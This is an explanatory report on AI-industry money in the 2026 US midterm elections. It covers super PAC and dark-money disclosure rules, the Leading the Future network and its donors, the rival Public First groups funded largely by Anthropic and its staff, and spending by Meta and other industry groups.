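# AI industry money in the 2026 US midterms and the campaign for data centers

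## What are super PACs and dark-money groups, and why did the AI industry turn to them?

Investors and executives in the artificial intelligence (AI) industry paid for one of the largest single-industry political efforts of the campaign for the US midterm elections of 3 November 2026. They mainly used super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they give nothing to candidates and do not coordinate their spending with them. The largest AI super PAC, Leading the Future, was backed by people who wanted light national rules for AI. It worked with a Democratic arm (Think Big), a Republican arm (American Mission) and an allied nonprofit, Build American AI, which on 31 August opened a campaign in favour of data centers, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI. A rival set of groups, the Public First network, was funded largely by the AI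 company Anthropic and its staff and supported candidates who favoured stronger safeguards. Democrats won control of Congress. Chow (2026) reported in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that the pro-AI super PACs had struggled to turn their spending into victories.

None of this would have been legal in the same form before 2010.

### Two court rulings

Until that year, federal law barred corporations and unions from spending their own funds on ads that urged a vote for or against a federal candidate. It also barred them from paying for broadcast ads that merely mentioned a candidate shortly before an election. Citizens United, a nonprofit corporation, wanted to pay cable companies to offer its film about Hillary Clinton to viewers for free during the 2008 primaries. It sued the Federal Election Commission (FEC), the agency that receives and publishes federal campaign-finance reports.

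On 21 January 2010 the Supreme Court struck the ban down. According to the FEC's summary of *Citizens United v. FEC*, the majority rejected the older argument that great corporate wealth distorts public debate. It also held that spending independent of a candidate does not corrupt, because it carries less danger of money being traded for favours. The Court left the ban on corporate gifts to candidates in place. It also upheld the disclosure rules, so sponsors must still identify themselves in their ads and report what they spend.

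Two months later, a federal appeals court in Washington extended this reasoning to contributions. SpeechNow.org, a group that wanted to pool individuals' money for independent ads, had challenged the $5,000 limit on contributions to it. The judges held that if independent spending cannot corrupt, neither can contributions to a group that only spends independently. They struck down the limit but upheld the requirement to report donors.

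The legal basis for super PACs depends on their spending being independent. According to the FEC's account of the case, a lower court doubted this after the 2004 elections, seeing "nominally independent" groups with close party ties as natural channels for selling access. The Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) calls for tougher rules to keep outside spending separate from campaigns; the center is a nonprofit that wants the 2010 framework overturned. The Supreme Court, however, has held that the First Amendment protects political speech whatever the speaker's wealth.

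### Who may give, and who must tell

The FEC's *Registering as a Super PAC* defines a super PAC as a committee that may take unlimited contributions from individuals, corporations, unions and other political committees. It spends the money mainly on independent expenditures, which support or oppose a named candidate without coordination with any campaign. It must register within ten days of raising or spending more than $1,000 in a calendar year.

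A candidate's committee runs the campaign, including writing the candidate's script and planning the race. A super PAC may not help it do either. The committee can accept only limited sums from each donor and nothing from corporations. It reports its receipts and spending every quarter, with extra reports around elections.

A 501(c)(4) is a "social welfare" nonprofit, named after the section of the tax code that covers it. It may do some campaign work, but the IRS, the federal tax agency, does not allow politics to be its primary activity. These groups appeal to donors because they offer privacy. Each group files an annual return that describes its political activities, but the public version generally omits anything that would identify donors, as the Congressional Research Service's *Tax-Exempt Organizations Under Internal Revenue Code Section 501(c)* explains. Politically active organisations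 that need not publish their donors' names are therefore called "dark-money groups". Campaigning by these nonprofits has grown considerably in recent decades, and the Joint Committee on Taxation's *Present Law and Background Relating to the Federal Tax Treatment* gives their donors' relative anonymity as one explanation.

State-level committees work on races for governor, legislature and other state offices. They answer to state law and generally file with state agencies, so their money is missing from the FEC's database and from federal totals. In Colorado, for example, independent expenditure committees register with the Secretary of State on a state form. The missing AI industry money includes $65 million that Meta, the owner of Facebook, put into state-level super PACs, according to *The Rise of Corporate Supremacist Super PACs* (Claypool, 2026), a study for the consumer group Public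 Citizen.

### One dollar, two routes

Suppose that an AI investor gives $1 million to a super PAC on 1 September 2026, and on 10 October the super PAC spends some of it on a television ad attacking a House candidate. The ad gives the super PAC's name on screen and aloud, and states that no candidate authorised it. The name may mean nothing to the viewer, but the super PAC soon has to report the spending. Under the FEC's *Independent expenditures*, a committee that has spent $10,000 or more on a race must report the ad within 48 hours of its airing. In the last weeks before an election, the threshold drops to $1,000 and the deadline to 24 hours.

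Those fast reports cover spending, while the committee names the investor in its regular report. For a September gift, that report was due on 15 October if the committee filed quarterly and on 20 October if it filed monthly. A voter who knew where to look could therefore connect the donor to the ad about two weeks before election day.

The last report before the election covered money received up to 14 October, and the next was not due until 3 December, according to the FEC's *2026 Quarterly reports*. A gift made after 14 October would therefore not have been disclosed until after the election. The Congressional Research Service's *Super PACs in Federal Elections* also points out that a super PAC's reports need not show the original source of its money. If the investor gives through a company or a nonprofit, the report lists that organization instead.

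If the investor gives the same dollar to a 501(c)(4), the nonprofit can buy a television ad about the jobs that data centers bring, without mentioning a candidate. Federal election law treats this as an "issue" ad, and the FEC receives no report of it. The public sees the nonprofit's name and can later read its tax return, which doesn't name the investor.

The rules are slightly stricter if the ad mentions a candidate, for example by asking viewers to phone their senator about AI. According to the FEC's *Making electioneering communications*, the stricter rules apply if the ad runs on broadcast, cable or satellite within 30 days of a primary or 60 days of a general election, and can reach at least 50,000 people in the candidate's state or district. They don't apply to ads placed only online. For the 2026 general election, the 60 days began on 4 September. An ad that meets these conditions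 must name its sponsor, and a sponsor that has spent more than $10,000 must report to the FEC within 24 hours.

Even then the donor usually stays hidden, because a corporation has to name only donors who gave specifically for the ad. In an example from the FEC's *Electioneering communications*, a man donates $15,000 to a corporation for a radio ad about a senator, and the corporation has to name him. It would not have to if he had given the money for its general work. A nonprofit may also tell people outright how to vote, but it must report that spending once it passes $250 on an election, according to the FEC's *Other filers*.

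Ads from super PACs and dark-money groups look much alike on screen, but a reporter or voter can find out different things about them afterwards.

The FEC could not enforce these rules in 2026 because it lacked the four members it needs to act. CBS News' *The nation's campaign finance regulator can't enforce the law* (2026) reported that it was down to two in October. By early December, it had gone 19 months without enough members to hold a meeting on possible violations, its longest such stretch in half a century, according to a New York Times report excerpted in Political Wire's *Federal Campaign Watchdog Hobbled as 2028 Race Looms* (2026). The commission still received filings, but it did not act on complaints about them.

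### The crypto model

Any industry could have used these tools after 2010. AI investors followed the example of cryptocurrency companies in the 2024 elections, particularly a super PAC called Fairshake. Its funders included the crypto exchange Coinbase, the payments company Ripple Labs and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz.

Fairshake built a reserve before spending on candidates of both parties. It and its affiliates entered 2024 with more than $85 million (Fortune, 2024), when most candidates were still raising money for their primaries. By late September, three crypto super PACs had spent $120 million on the elections, supporting Republicans and Democrats whom the industry considered friendly, according to *The Crypto Industry Could Decide the Fate of the Senate* (Moore, 2024). A month later, *Crypto's Political Money Cannon Still Has Millions to Deploy* (Bloomberg, 2024) reported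 that Fairshake had spent $140 million across dozens of congressional races and had more than $40 million left to spend. Super PACs of every kind reported $2.72 billion of independent expenditures in that election cycle (FEC, 2025), so the $140 million alone was about 5% of the total.

Fairshake made its reputation in Ohio's 2024 Senate race, which the Democratic incumbent, Sherrod Brown, lost to the Republican Bernie Moreno. Brown chaired the Senate Banking Committee and had described crypto as a copy of a broken banking system "with even less accountability". Fairshake announced in March 2024 that it would oppose him. By October 2024, its affiliate Defend American Jobs had spent more than $38 million on ads promoting Moreno and attacking Brown, according to The Intercept (2024).

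It is hard to say how much the ads contributed to Brown's defeat, since Donald Trump carried Ohio comfortably on the same ballot. They had a clearer effect on his next Senate campaign, in 2026, when he took a softer line on crypto without the industry buying another ad. By May, according to Axios' *GOP to crypto* (2026), Republicans were worried that Fairshake would stay out of the race. Fairshake had rebuilt its reserve to $141 million by July 2025, according to The Land's *Crypto spent millions to defeat Sherrod Brown and elect allies*.

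Claypool and the Campaign Legal Center both describe the AI effort as a copy of Fairshake's. Claypool's organisation and the Center campaign against corporate election money, so they have a reason to link the two, but the overlap in people supports the comparison. Josh Vlasto, a leader of Fairshake and a former aide to the Democratic senator Chuck Schumer, also leads Leading the Future, alongside Zac Moffatt, who was digital director of Mitt Romney's Republican presidential campaign. Andreessen Horowitz helped to fund both super PACs.

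### What was at stake

The industry's main dispute was over who should regulate AI. States had moved faster than Congress, and AI companies wanted preemption, a federal law overriding state laws on the same subject. In 2025, Congress considered a moratorium that would have blocked at least 200 state laws, according to a Public Citizen count cited in Bloomberg Government's *State Policymakers On Guard Against Future Federal AI Preemption* (2025). The laws ranged from bans on AI-generated deepfakes to rules for self-driving vehicles. Supporters argued that companies could not reasonably operate under a patchwork of state requirements. Opponents feared that Congress would override the state laws and put little or nothing in their place.

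Congress twice failed to preempt state AI laws in 2025. In July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a moratorium on those laws from Trump's tax bill. Tech Brew's *Trump and congressional GOP revive push to block state AI laws* (2025) describes it as a ten-year ban and Bloomberg Government as a five-year one; negotiators had offered to halve the term in the final days. In December Steve Scalise, the Republican House majority leader, gave up on adding preemption to the annual defense bill. Transformer's *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle* suggested that this second defeat might do the industry more lasting harm than the first.

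Trump then turned to an executive order. An early draft told the attorney general to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and it attached conditions to federal grants. Axios' *What Trump could do next on state AI laws* (2025) said this approach would have "far less teeth" than legislation. A president can sue a state but cannot repeal its laws. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported that by June 2026 states were increasingly regulating AI despite Trump's warning. Only Congress could give the industry what it wanted, and the whole House and about a third of the Senate were up for election that November.

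The industry also needed places to build data centers, which take land, a great deal of electricity and often a great deal of water. Local boards, state legislatures and utility regulators control much of the access to these resources, and a friendly majority in Congress would not settle a zoning dispute in a rural county. The Campaign Legal Center cites a Gallup poll in which 70 percent of Americans opposed building AI data centers in their area. It therefore makes sense for the industry to fund ads promoting data centers as well as ads for candidates, and a nonprofit can run the data center ads without naming its donors.

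### Timeline, August 2025 to November 2026

- August 2025: Leading the Future launches.
- December 2025: Republican leaders leave preemption out of the defense bill. Trump issues an executive order against state AI laws.
- February 2026: Anthropic pledges $20 million to a group that supports candidates who favour AI regulation.
- 20 March 2026: The White House publishes a legislative framework that includes preemption and, as the law firm Proskauer (2026) noted, asks Congress to pass it by the end of the year.
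- 4 June 2026: Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, have a draft bill that would preempt state laws for three years. A safety group objects that it does too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).
- June 2026: Alex Bores, the author of an AI regulation bill in New York's legislature, loses a Democratic primary for Congress. The two AI networks had spent $21.3 million for and against him, on The Intercept's figures as given in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026).
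- 31 August 2026: Build American AI opens its campaign for data centers.
- 22 October 2026: Super PACs' last regular reports before the election fall due.
- 3 November 2026: Democrats win control of Congress. The AI super PACs' biggest general-election bet, in South Carolina, loses, as Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reported two days later.
- 13 November 2026: Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, finds members of the new Congress eager to regulate AI heavily. Any bill would still have to survive Trump's veto.

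## Who funds and runs Leading the Future, and what does it want?

Leading the Future dates from 15 August 2025, according to Wikipedia's *Leading the Future*, and its organisers announced it ten days later. Georgia CEO's *AI Industry Launches "Leading the Future" to Drive U.S. AI Leadership* (2025) reproduces their launch statement, which presented the group as the AI industry's first "comprehensive, bipartisan effort" to win political support and elect friendly candidates. The organisers said backers had already committed more than $100 million, and named Andreessen Horowitz; Greg Brockman, president of the AI company OpenAI, and his wife Anna; the investors Ron Conway and Joe Lonsdale; and the AI search company Perplexity.

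Two political consultants run the group. Zac Moffatt founded Targeted Victory, a digital campaign firm whose clients include more than half of the Republican leadership in Congress. Josh Vlasto has worked for Democrats. Besides his work for Schumer and Fairshake, he was chief of staff to Andrew Cuomo when Cuomo was governor of New York.

They planned federal and state super PACs that would make independent expenditures for and against candidates, in both primaries and general elections. They also planned 501(c)(4) nonprofits that would develop policy, score legislators on their records, organise supporters and answer critics. The nonprofit Build American AI followed in the autumn. The first campaigns were to be in New York, California, Illinois and Ohio.

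### The donors

Four people gave $75 million of the $75.5 million that the super PAC reported raising up to the end of March 2026, according to Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker*, which draws on FEC filings. They were Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who founded Andreessen Horowitz, and the Brockmans. Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry’s $51 Million Midterm Haul* and *Andreessen, Horowitz Boost AI Super PAC to Over $50 Million* (both 2026) make it possible to date Andreessen's and Horowitz's gifts.

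| Donor | 2025 | January–March 2026 | Total to 31 March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marc Andreessen | $12.5m | $12.5m | $25m |
| Ben Horowitz | $12.5m | $12.5m | $25m |
| Greg Brockman | $12.5m | none | $12.5m |
| Anna Brockman | $12.5m | none | $12.5m |

Perplexity gave $100,000. That leaves about $440,000 for everyone else, including Conway and Lonsdale, a co-founder of the data company Palantir. Yet NOTUS reported that the super PAC listed both men among its main donors for 2025. Either they gave the super PAC little compared with the other four, or they gave to a nonprofit or a state committee, whose donors do not appear in FEC filings. The second is possible because the group said that it and its affiliates raised $125 million in 2025, more than twice what the federal filings show.

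Leading the Future said that the Brockmans would give $25 million in 2025 and another $25 million in 2026, but they gave only the first, according to New York Times reporting summarised in *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026). In February, Leading the Future told the newspaper to expect the second gift by the end of March. It did not arrive by then or in the following quarter, and in June Brockman told OpenAI staff that the couple had "no plans to donate more at this time". He made no public announcement, and the newspaper broke the story only on 30 September. Accounts that credit the Brockmans with giving Leading the Future $50 million therefore include $25 million that was promised but not given.

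Brockman gave a separate $25 million to MAGA Inc., President Trump's super PAC, in the second half of 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Schwarzman, OpenAI’s Brockman Boost $102 Million Trump War Chest* (2026).

### From the parent to the two arms

Leading the Future had bought no candidate ads in its own name by early June 2026, according to Transformer's tracker. It instead funded its Republican arm, American Mission, and its Democratic arm, Think Big. The network's ads in Democratic primaries therefore carried Think Big's name rather than that of a group also helping Republicans.

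The parent sent each of its two arms $5 million on 15 December 2025 and another $5 million on 24 February 2026. It sent each $10 million more in the second quarter, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms*. That brought each arm's total to $20 million by the end of June. A state-level committee, American Mission Florida, received $3 million in the first quarter, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up*.

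Think Big spent its money faster than American Mission did. After New York's June primary, the Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group, counted more than $15 million of spending by Think Big in ten Democratic House races and more than $8 million by American Mission in 18 Republican races for the House and Senate. Much of the difference comes from the campaign against Alex Bores in Manhattan.

The parent started the quarter with $51.1 million, transferred out $20 million, and still had $31.5 million at the end of June, so its new receipts can't have been much more than its running costs. With the Brockmans' second gift missing, the super PAC was relying largely on money it had raised by March.

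### One national framework

At its launch, Leading the Future said it would oppose policies that "stifle innovation" or "enable China to gain global AI superiority", along with the politicians behind them. Its main demand soon narrowed to one national standard in place of differing state laws. In late 2025 the group and Build American AI ran a $10 million campaign for such preemption. In CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026), Vlasto asked for a "broad, national, consistent framework" and called the matter urgent because companies and the public were adopting AI so quickly.

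The group's main reasons are jobs and competition with China. In Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC endorses three Dems* (2026), Vlasto said the candidates it backed would pass a framework that "creates jobs for American workers" and would help the country win the AI race. The group argues, roughly, that AI already brings in hundreds of billions of dollars of investment a year, and that if states constrain or delay development, some of that investment and the work that comes with it will be lost and Chinese developers will gain ground. The argument is weakest on the size of this effect. The organisers gave no estimate in their launch statement of how much state laws slow American companies, and a law that requires a few weeks of paperwork from a large developer would slow it far less than one that stops it releasing a product.

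A national standard could also be strict or lenient. Vlasto and Moffatt said in April 2026 that it should protect "the safety of users, families, and communities", but that goal does not specify what companies would have to do. The group's reactions to bills are a better guide to how strict a standard it wants.

### The safeguards it accepts

From the start, Vlasto and Moffatt denied that they wanted deregulation. They said in The Decoder's *Tech investors and AI firms are launching a US political network* that their goal was "sensible guardrails". CNBC found that Leading the Future and its rival, the Public First network, both wanted protections for children online.

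The group's response to New York's RAISE Act, an AI safety law, shows more precisely what regulation the group will accept. Bores, then a member of the state assembly, was the law's lead sponsor. Before signing it in December 2025, Governor Kathy Hochul got legislators to weaken the reporting requirements for AI companies and reduce the penalties, which brought the law close to one that California had already passed. Leading the Future came to support the final version but still spent about $8 million against Bores. CNBC reported that this was largely because he had pushed for the stronger version.

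In Illinois, Build American AI similarly endorsed an AI safety bill, SB 315, only after it had passed, according to Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future*. So by the summer of 2026 the group accepted some reporting duties and penalties, even in state law, at about the level California had set. It had not campaigned for either law while legislators were still writing it.

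### Critics and the group's reply

Some opponents think the talk of a framework is a cover. *Bleeding the Future*, by QuitGPT, a campaign to boycott ChatGPT, said Leading the Future's main goal was to "destroy AI regulation by any means". QuitGPT's organisers assembled more than 50 organisations, including the climate group Sunrise and the campaign-finance group End Citizens United, to ask politicians to refuse Leading the Future's support. In April, several advocacy organisations made the same request in a letter to Democrats, citing rising costs, harms to children, threats to jobs and the concentration of power in a few technology companies.

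Leading the Future declared its opposition to Bores more than a year before the midterms. He told Lapowsky in *The “guerilla warrior” who taught OpenAI to fight* that the early announcement was mainly meant to frighten other politicians out of acting on AI. If he was right, the group could gain from the threat even where it never bought an ad.

The Campaign Legal Center argues that a very small number of people with a financial interest in AI are deciding which views candidates hear, and that they crowd out workers, researchers and residents who are also affected. This objection would hold even if Leading the Future's policies were good. The donor list supports the claim that the number of people is small. Andreessen and Horowitz, whose firm is a major investor in AI, supplied two thirds of the super PAC's reported money up to March.

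Accused of being hostile to regulation, Vlasto says the group backs people who want rules. The three Democrats it endorsed in May had all said that AI needs regulating, citing concerns that included privacy, security, jobs and the environment. He told CNBC that the group was not against state laws and cited the RAISE Act as evidence. In Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025), he and Moffatt also accused "ideological groups" of spreading misinformation about AI.

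The claim that the group wants to destroy all regulation goes too far, given the laws it now supports. But Vlasto's example, the RAISE Act, is weak evidence against that claim, because the group endorsed the act after Hochul had softened it and only months after paying for a campaign to have Congress override state AI laws.

### Is it OpenAI's super PAC?

In February 2026, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, told staff in a memo that the company would not give to political action committees or 501(c)(4) groups. He told Gold, in *Why OpenAI says it isn’t spending on Super PACs*, that the company wanted to keep control of its political spending. Employees nevertheless pressed him at a tense meeting in May to clarify OpenAI's relationship with Leading the Future.

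OpenAI gave its fullest answer on 1 June in *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026). It said that it had never given to a super PAC, a candidate or a campaign, and that it had no employee-funded committee. It said the Brockmans had supported Leading the Future personally, and that OpenAI did not direct the group or "have visibility into their operations". It added that "no outside political group" spoke for it. It also said that advocacy groups should not use astroturfing, which means passing off paid campaigning as a grassroots movement. Days later, Build American AI admitted that one of its outside vendors was behind several anonymous accounts on X.

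About ten days after the statement, Brockman told staff that he felt "terrible" that the super PAC had become a distraction for them and that he planned no further donations. *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) draws on internal Slack messages and credits the staff with his change of course. Brockman's explanation fits that account, but he had other reasons to hesitate. He had said in a May interview that he did not agree with all of the group's spending decisions.

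Federal filings list the Brockmans but not OpenAI, which supports the company's account as far as the filings' coverage allows. The Campaign Legal Center contradicts that account, naming OpenAI among the developers that have paid AI super PACs and dark-money groups.

OpenAI's staff were more involved in the founding than the June statement suggests. Lehane, who had earlier set up Fairshake, was one of several people who advised on creating Leading the Future, its two party arms and Build American AI, according to Transformer. Before the launch he talked with Collin McCune, Andreessen Horowitz's head of government affairs, according to a Wikipedia text in The Washington Times' *Leading the Future*. People in AI policy circles believe that Lehane also picked Vlasto as co-leader. Neither OpenAI nor Leading the Future denied this when Transformer asked.

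The evidence shows that Lehane advised on the super PAC, but not that he conceived it, although the Tech Oversight Project, a watchdog group, calls it his "brainchild". OpenAI says that the founders consulted him in 2025 and that he has no current involvement. Lehane has said he advised Brockman on political spending only "in a very general way", and that OpenAI was not "so much into the tactics" of the group.

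In May Nathan Leamer, the executive director of Build American AI, told Transformer by text message that four entities funded his project and that "OpenAI is just one of them". He later added that the "corporate funders all have a say" but dealt with Moffatt and Vlasto, who ran Leading the Future, and that Leading the Future funded his nonprofit. Jesse Hunt, a spokesman for Leading the Future, replied that no part of the group's network had ever received money from OpenAI and that Moffatt and Vlasto alone made the decisions. OpenAI said that neither it nor the Brockmans had given to Build American AI.

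Leamer may have been using the company's name as shorthand for its president. Outsiders cannot check, because the nonprofit does not publish its donors. The super PAC's accounts do rule out the possibility that its reported donors paid for the nonprofit through the super PAC. By the end of March it had spent $24.4 million, of which $23 million went to the two arms and the Florida committee. The remaining $1.4 million could not have paid for the eight-figure advertising campaign that Build American AI had planned to run by the spring, so most of that money must have come from somewhere else.

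By then OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz were diverging on policy. In the spring OpenAI dropped its support for an Illinois bill that would have shielded AI companies from liability and endorsed SB 315 instead. It also suggested that the Illinois, New York and California measures could become the model for federal law. The American Innovators Network, a group backed by Andreessen Horowitz, opposed both SB 315 and the RAISE Act. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, published in September, Lehane (2026) called for "mandatory, capability-based national AI safety regulation" and promised to keep supporting state bills until Congress acted. Leading the Future had softened its position on some state laws by June, but its arms kept spending to support candidates who opposed strict rules.

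## Which other AI-funded groups spent money, and for what?

People who build AI also funded Leading the Future's main opponent, the nonprofit Public First Action. Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman from Utah, and Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman from Oklahoma, founded it in November 2025 to counter Leading the Future. It works with three super PACs. Jobs and Democracy PAC backs Democrats, Defending Our Values PAC backs Republicans, and Public First PAC mostly collects money and passes it to the other two.

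By the end of June 2026 the network had spent $20 million and backed candidates in 11 races, and Carson told CNBC that he planned to enter 50 to 60 by November. It supported candidates from both parties, including Republicans Pete Ricketts, a senator from Nebraska, and Kevin Hern, a Senate candidate in Oklahoma, and Democrat Brian Poindexter, a House candidate in Ohio.

### Anthropic's gifts and the condition on them

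On 12 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that it was giving Public First Action $20 million. The company said that "vast resources" had gone to groups on the other side and that it did not want to stay out of the debate. Reuters' *Anthropic to donate $20 million to US political group backing AI regulation* (2026) described the gift as money for candidates who support regulation, and most observers expected it to pay for campaign ads.

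In April, an Anthropic spokesperson said in Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* that the company had barred the nonprofit from using its money to influence federal elections. In February, Anthropic had described the money as supporting public education and policy work but hadn't mentioned a restriction. It gave another $20 million in July, and its announcement (Anthropic, 2026) said that neither gift may be used to influence the election of any candidate for federal, state or local office.

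The money can still pay for issue ads, according to NDTV's *AI Firm Anthropic Donates $20 Million To Support AI Regulation Lobbying*, a Reuters report on the July gift. ABC News' *The AI industry is all in for the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that by early April Public First Action had run ads thanking three members of Congress for their records on AI. One was Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican then running for governor of Tennessee. An ad that thanks a candidate in an election year comes close to campaigning, and Anthropic did not say in either announcement whether its money could pay for such an ad.

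The gifts may also have helped the network's campaigning indirectly. The nonprofit isn't allowed to make politics its primary activity, so the more it spends on education, the more of other donors' money it can spend on elections.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million of his own money to Public First PAC in May, without any such condition. Five other Anthropic employees gave a total of more than $2 million, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC* (2026), and a Google DeepMind employee gave $250,000. Anthropic employees therefore supplied most of the roughly $3.4 million the super PAC raised that quarter. It sent nearly all of this to Jobs and Democracy PAC, which was spending heavily on Alex Bores in New York.

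Axios reported that Jobs and Democracy PAC received far more from the nonprofit in the same quarter, nearly $10 million. If the nonprofit kept to the condition, none of that money came from Anthropic. The donors' names are not public. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* had traced at least $5.5 million that reached the super PACs this way by the spring. It described the arrangement as ironic because the group's top policy issue is transparency, and noted that Leading the Future's super PAC names its donors. Michael Cohen, an AI policy researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, who had given $500,000 openly, said that using a nonprofit this way "seems pretty standard".

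Public First Action said on 30 June that it had raised more than $80 million, $20 million of it in the previous ten days. Its organisers attributed the surge to anger at the industry's spending against candidates who favour regulation, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Anthropic's February gift made up a quarter of the $80 million, and its employees may have given much of the rest. Carson told CNBC that staff of OpenAI, Google and X had also given, but outsiders cannot work out how much came from each company's staff.

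### Where the two networks agree and differ

The two networks disagree most sharply over Leading the Future's main demand, preemption, in which federal law overrides state AI laws. Public First wants state laws to stand unless Congress passes stronger safeguards. But Carson told CNBC that preemption would be "a natural part of our constitutional order" given a "comprehensive federal approach". Both networks could therefore accept a federal law that preempts state laws. They disagree about how strict it has to be and who should regulate AI until Congress passes one, which could take a long time given its record.

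Public First and Leading the Future are closer on safety disclosure than their ads suggested. Public First wants developers of the most powerful models to show the public how they manage the risks. Leading the Future accepted similar requirements in the softened RAISE Act, so the dispute over Bores was largely about how much companies should have to report and how large the state's fines should be. Public First also wants rules aimed at AI-enabled biological weapons and cyberattacks.

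Anthropic itself goes further, and said when it announced its July gift that transparency was no longer enough. It wants developers to test models that could cause a catastrophe and submit them to independent evaluation, with civil penalties to enforce safe practices. It also wants governments to eventually be able to slow or block the release of a model that poses a serious risk of catastrophic harm.

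Child protection divides the networks least, and a candidate's support for such rules is a poor guide to which of the two would help.

Leading the Future and Public First also say they want to keep the United States ahead of China. Leading the Future would do this by freeing American companies from differing state laws, while Public First supports export controls on AI chips to slow China down.

### Does Anthropic's money serve Anthropic?

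Digital Journal reported that David Sacks, while he was President Trump's AI and crypto adviser, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means companies bend their industry's rules to their own advantage. A company that already employs many safety researchers can meet new safety rules more cheaply than a start-up can, so strict rules might protect it from competition. Sacks had a stake in the dispute as a venture capitalist and an ally of one of the groups opposing regulation.

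Molly White, an independent researcher who is critical of the tech industry but has no such stake, has made a similar point. She said in WYSU's *AI and tech are trying to influence the midterm elections* (2026) that the fight between the networks "really mirrors the corporate competition between OpenAI and Anthropic". The two companies compete for customers, staff and investors, and in the summer both were preparing to sell shares to the public.

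Anthropic answered the charge in its February announcement. It said the policies were not for its own benefit, since they would bring "more scrutiny of companies like ours, not less". It also denied wanting to hold back smaller developers and said transparency rules should apply only to companies building the most powerful models.

That is a good reply to the claim about start-ups, provided lawmakers keep the exemption, but it does not settle whether the rules would help Anthropic against its large competitors. Some of what the company asks for would clearly help its business. In July it called for action against "distillation attacks", in which someone trains a model on the answers of a stronger one without permission, and for tighter chip controls that would hold back Chinese developers. But a government power to block dangerous models could hurt Anthropic badly, since it builds some of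 the most capable ones, and a company that cared only about profit would have little reason to ask for it.

The Campaign Legal Center objects to the spending whatever the motive, and counts Anthropic among the few donors with interests at stake who, in its view, drown out everyone else. David Primo, a professor at the University of Rochester, was less concerned. He told ABC News that the big companies were divided, which was unusual, and that they were spending openly to persuade voters, not to bribe anyone. "This might actually be democracy functioning really well," he said. The companies did disagree, but much of Public First's money came from donors whom voters could not identify.

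### Smaller groups that wanted stricter rules

Several other groups opposed the industry's super PACs, and two of them backed Bores in the New York primary. Chris Larsen, a co-founder of the crypto company Ripple, launched one of them, You Can Push Back, which spent $3.3 million. According to *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026), a guide to the groups and their donors, staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and the trading firm Jane Street funded the other, Dream NYC.

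Gage distinguishes these groups and Public First from a camp she calls "AI populists", who worry less about the technology than about who controls it. They want to make the industry's money a liability for any candidate who receives it. One of their super PACs, Guardrails Alliance, draws support from AI industry employees and unions of teachers and professors. It had only about $400,000 at the end of June. Rob Flaherty, who worked on Kamala Harris's 2024 presidential campaign, helps lead another, Tomorrow Together. Both super PACs focused on defeating candidates.

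### Meta, Innovation Council Action and Nvidia

Three other efforts came from the industry's side, and their headline sums are hard to compare because the money was at different stages.

| Group | Donor | Sum | Pledged or spent? | Level | Aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's super PACs | Meta | $65 million | Put into the super PACs; about $1.9 million of spending traced by 22 June | State | Elect state politicians friendly to the tech industry |
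| Innovation Council Action | Not public | At least $100 million | Pledged; no election spending found | Mainly federal | Support politicians who back Trump's AI agenda |
| NVPAC | Nvidia employees | None announced | Planned in August | Federal | Give to candidates aligned with the company's policy goals |

Meta concentrated its spending on the states, where most new AI laws were coming from. It funded super PACs focused on AI policy in Texas and California, and together with Google it backed another for California's legislative races, according to WYSU.

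One of Meta's political groups, the American Technology Excellence Project, supports candidates from either party. Brian Baker, a Republican strategist, leads it, and the Democratic firm Hilltop Public Solutions helps manage it. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, hired Baker before the 2024 election to improve his relations with Republicans. Baker told Quartz (2025) that the country needed state legislators "who will champion our tech future, not cede it to global adversaries".

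The $65 million figure is Claypool's, and the $1.9 million figure comes from *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections* (2026), an online tracker. The tracker can easily miss some filings with state agencies, so its figure is probably too low. Even so, the gap is wide enough to make the $65 million a poor guide to what Meta's committees had spent by the summer. A committee can also do a lot with a small part of that sum, because state legislative races generally cost far less than congressional ones.

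Innovation Council Action promised more money but, as far as anyone has found, spent less. Taylor Budowich, Trump's former White House deputy chief of staff and earlier the head of MAGA Inc., launched the 501(c)(4) at the end of March 2026. He said in Fox News' *New pro-AI group backed by Trump allies plans $100M midterm spending push* that it would back policymakers who stood with Trump and "hold accountable the ones who don't". According to Axios, the group planned to score lawmakers on their support for the president's AI agenda and use the scores to decide whom to help.

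The White House was unhappy that AI donors were giving to Leading the Future, which also supports Democrats. Transformer's *What's happened to MAGA's $100m AI push?* describes Innovation Council Action, a new group of Trump's allies, as an answer to that problem. In June, Transformer searched federal and state records and found no spending by the group. A PAC with a similar name and the same website had filed to close on 30 April. Innovation Council Action replied that reports of its spending and structure were accurate and that its plans had never depended on that PAC.

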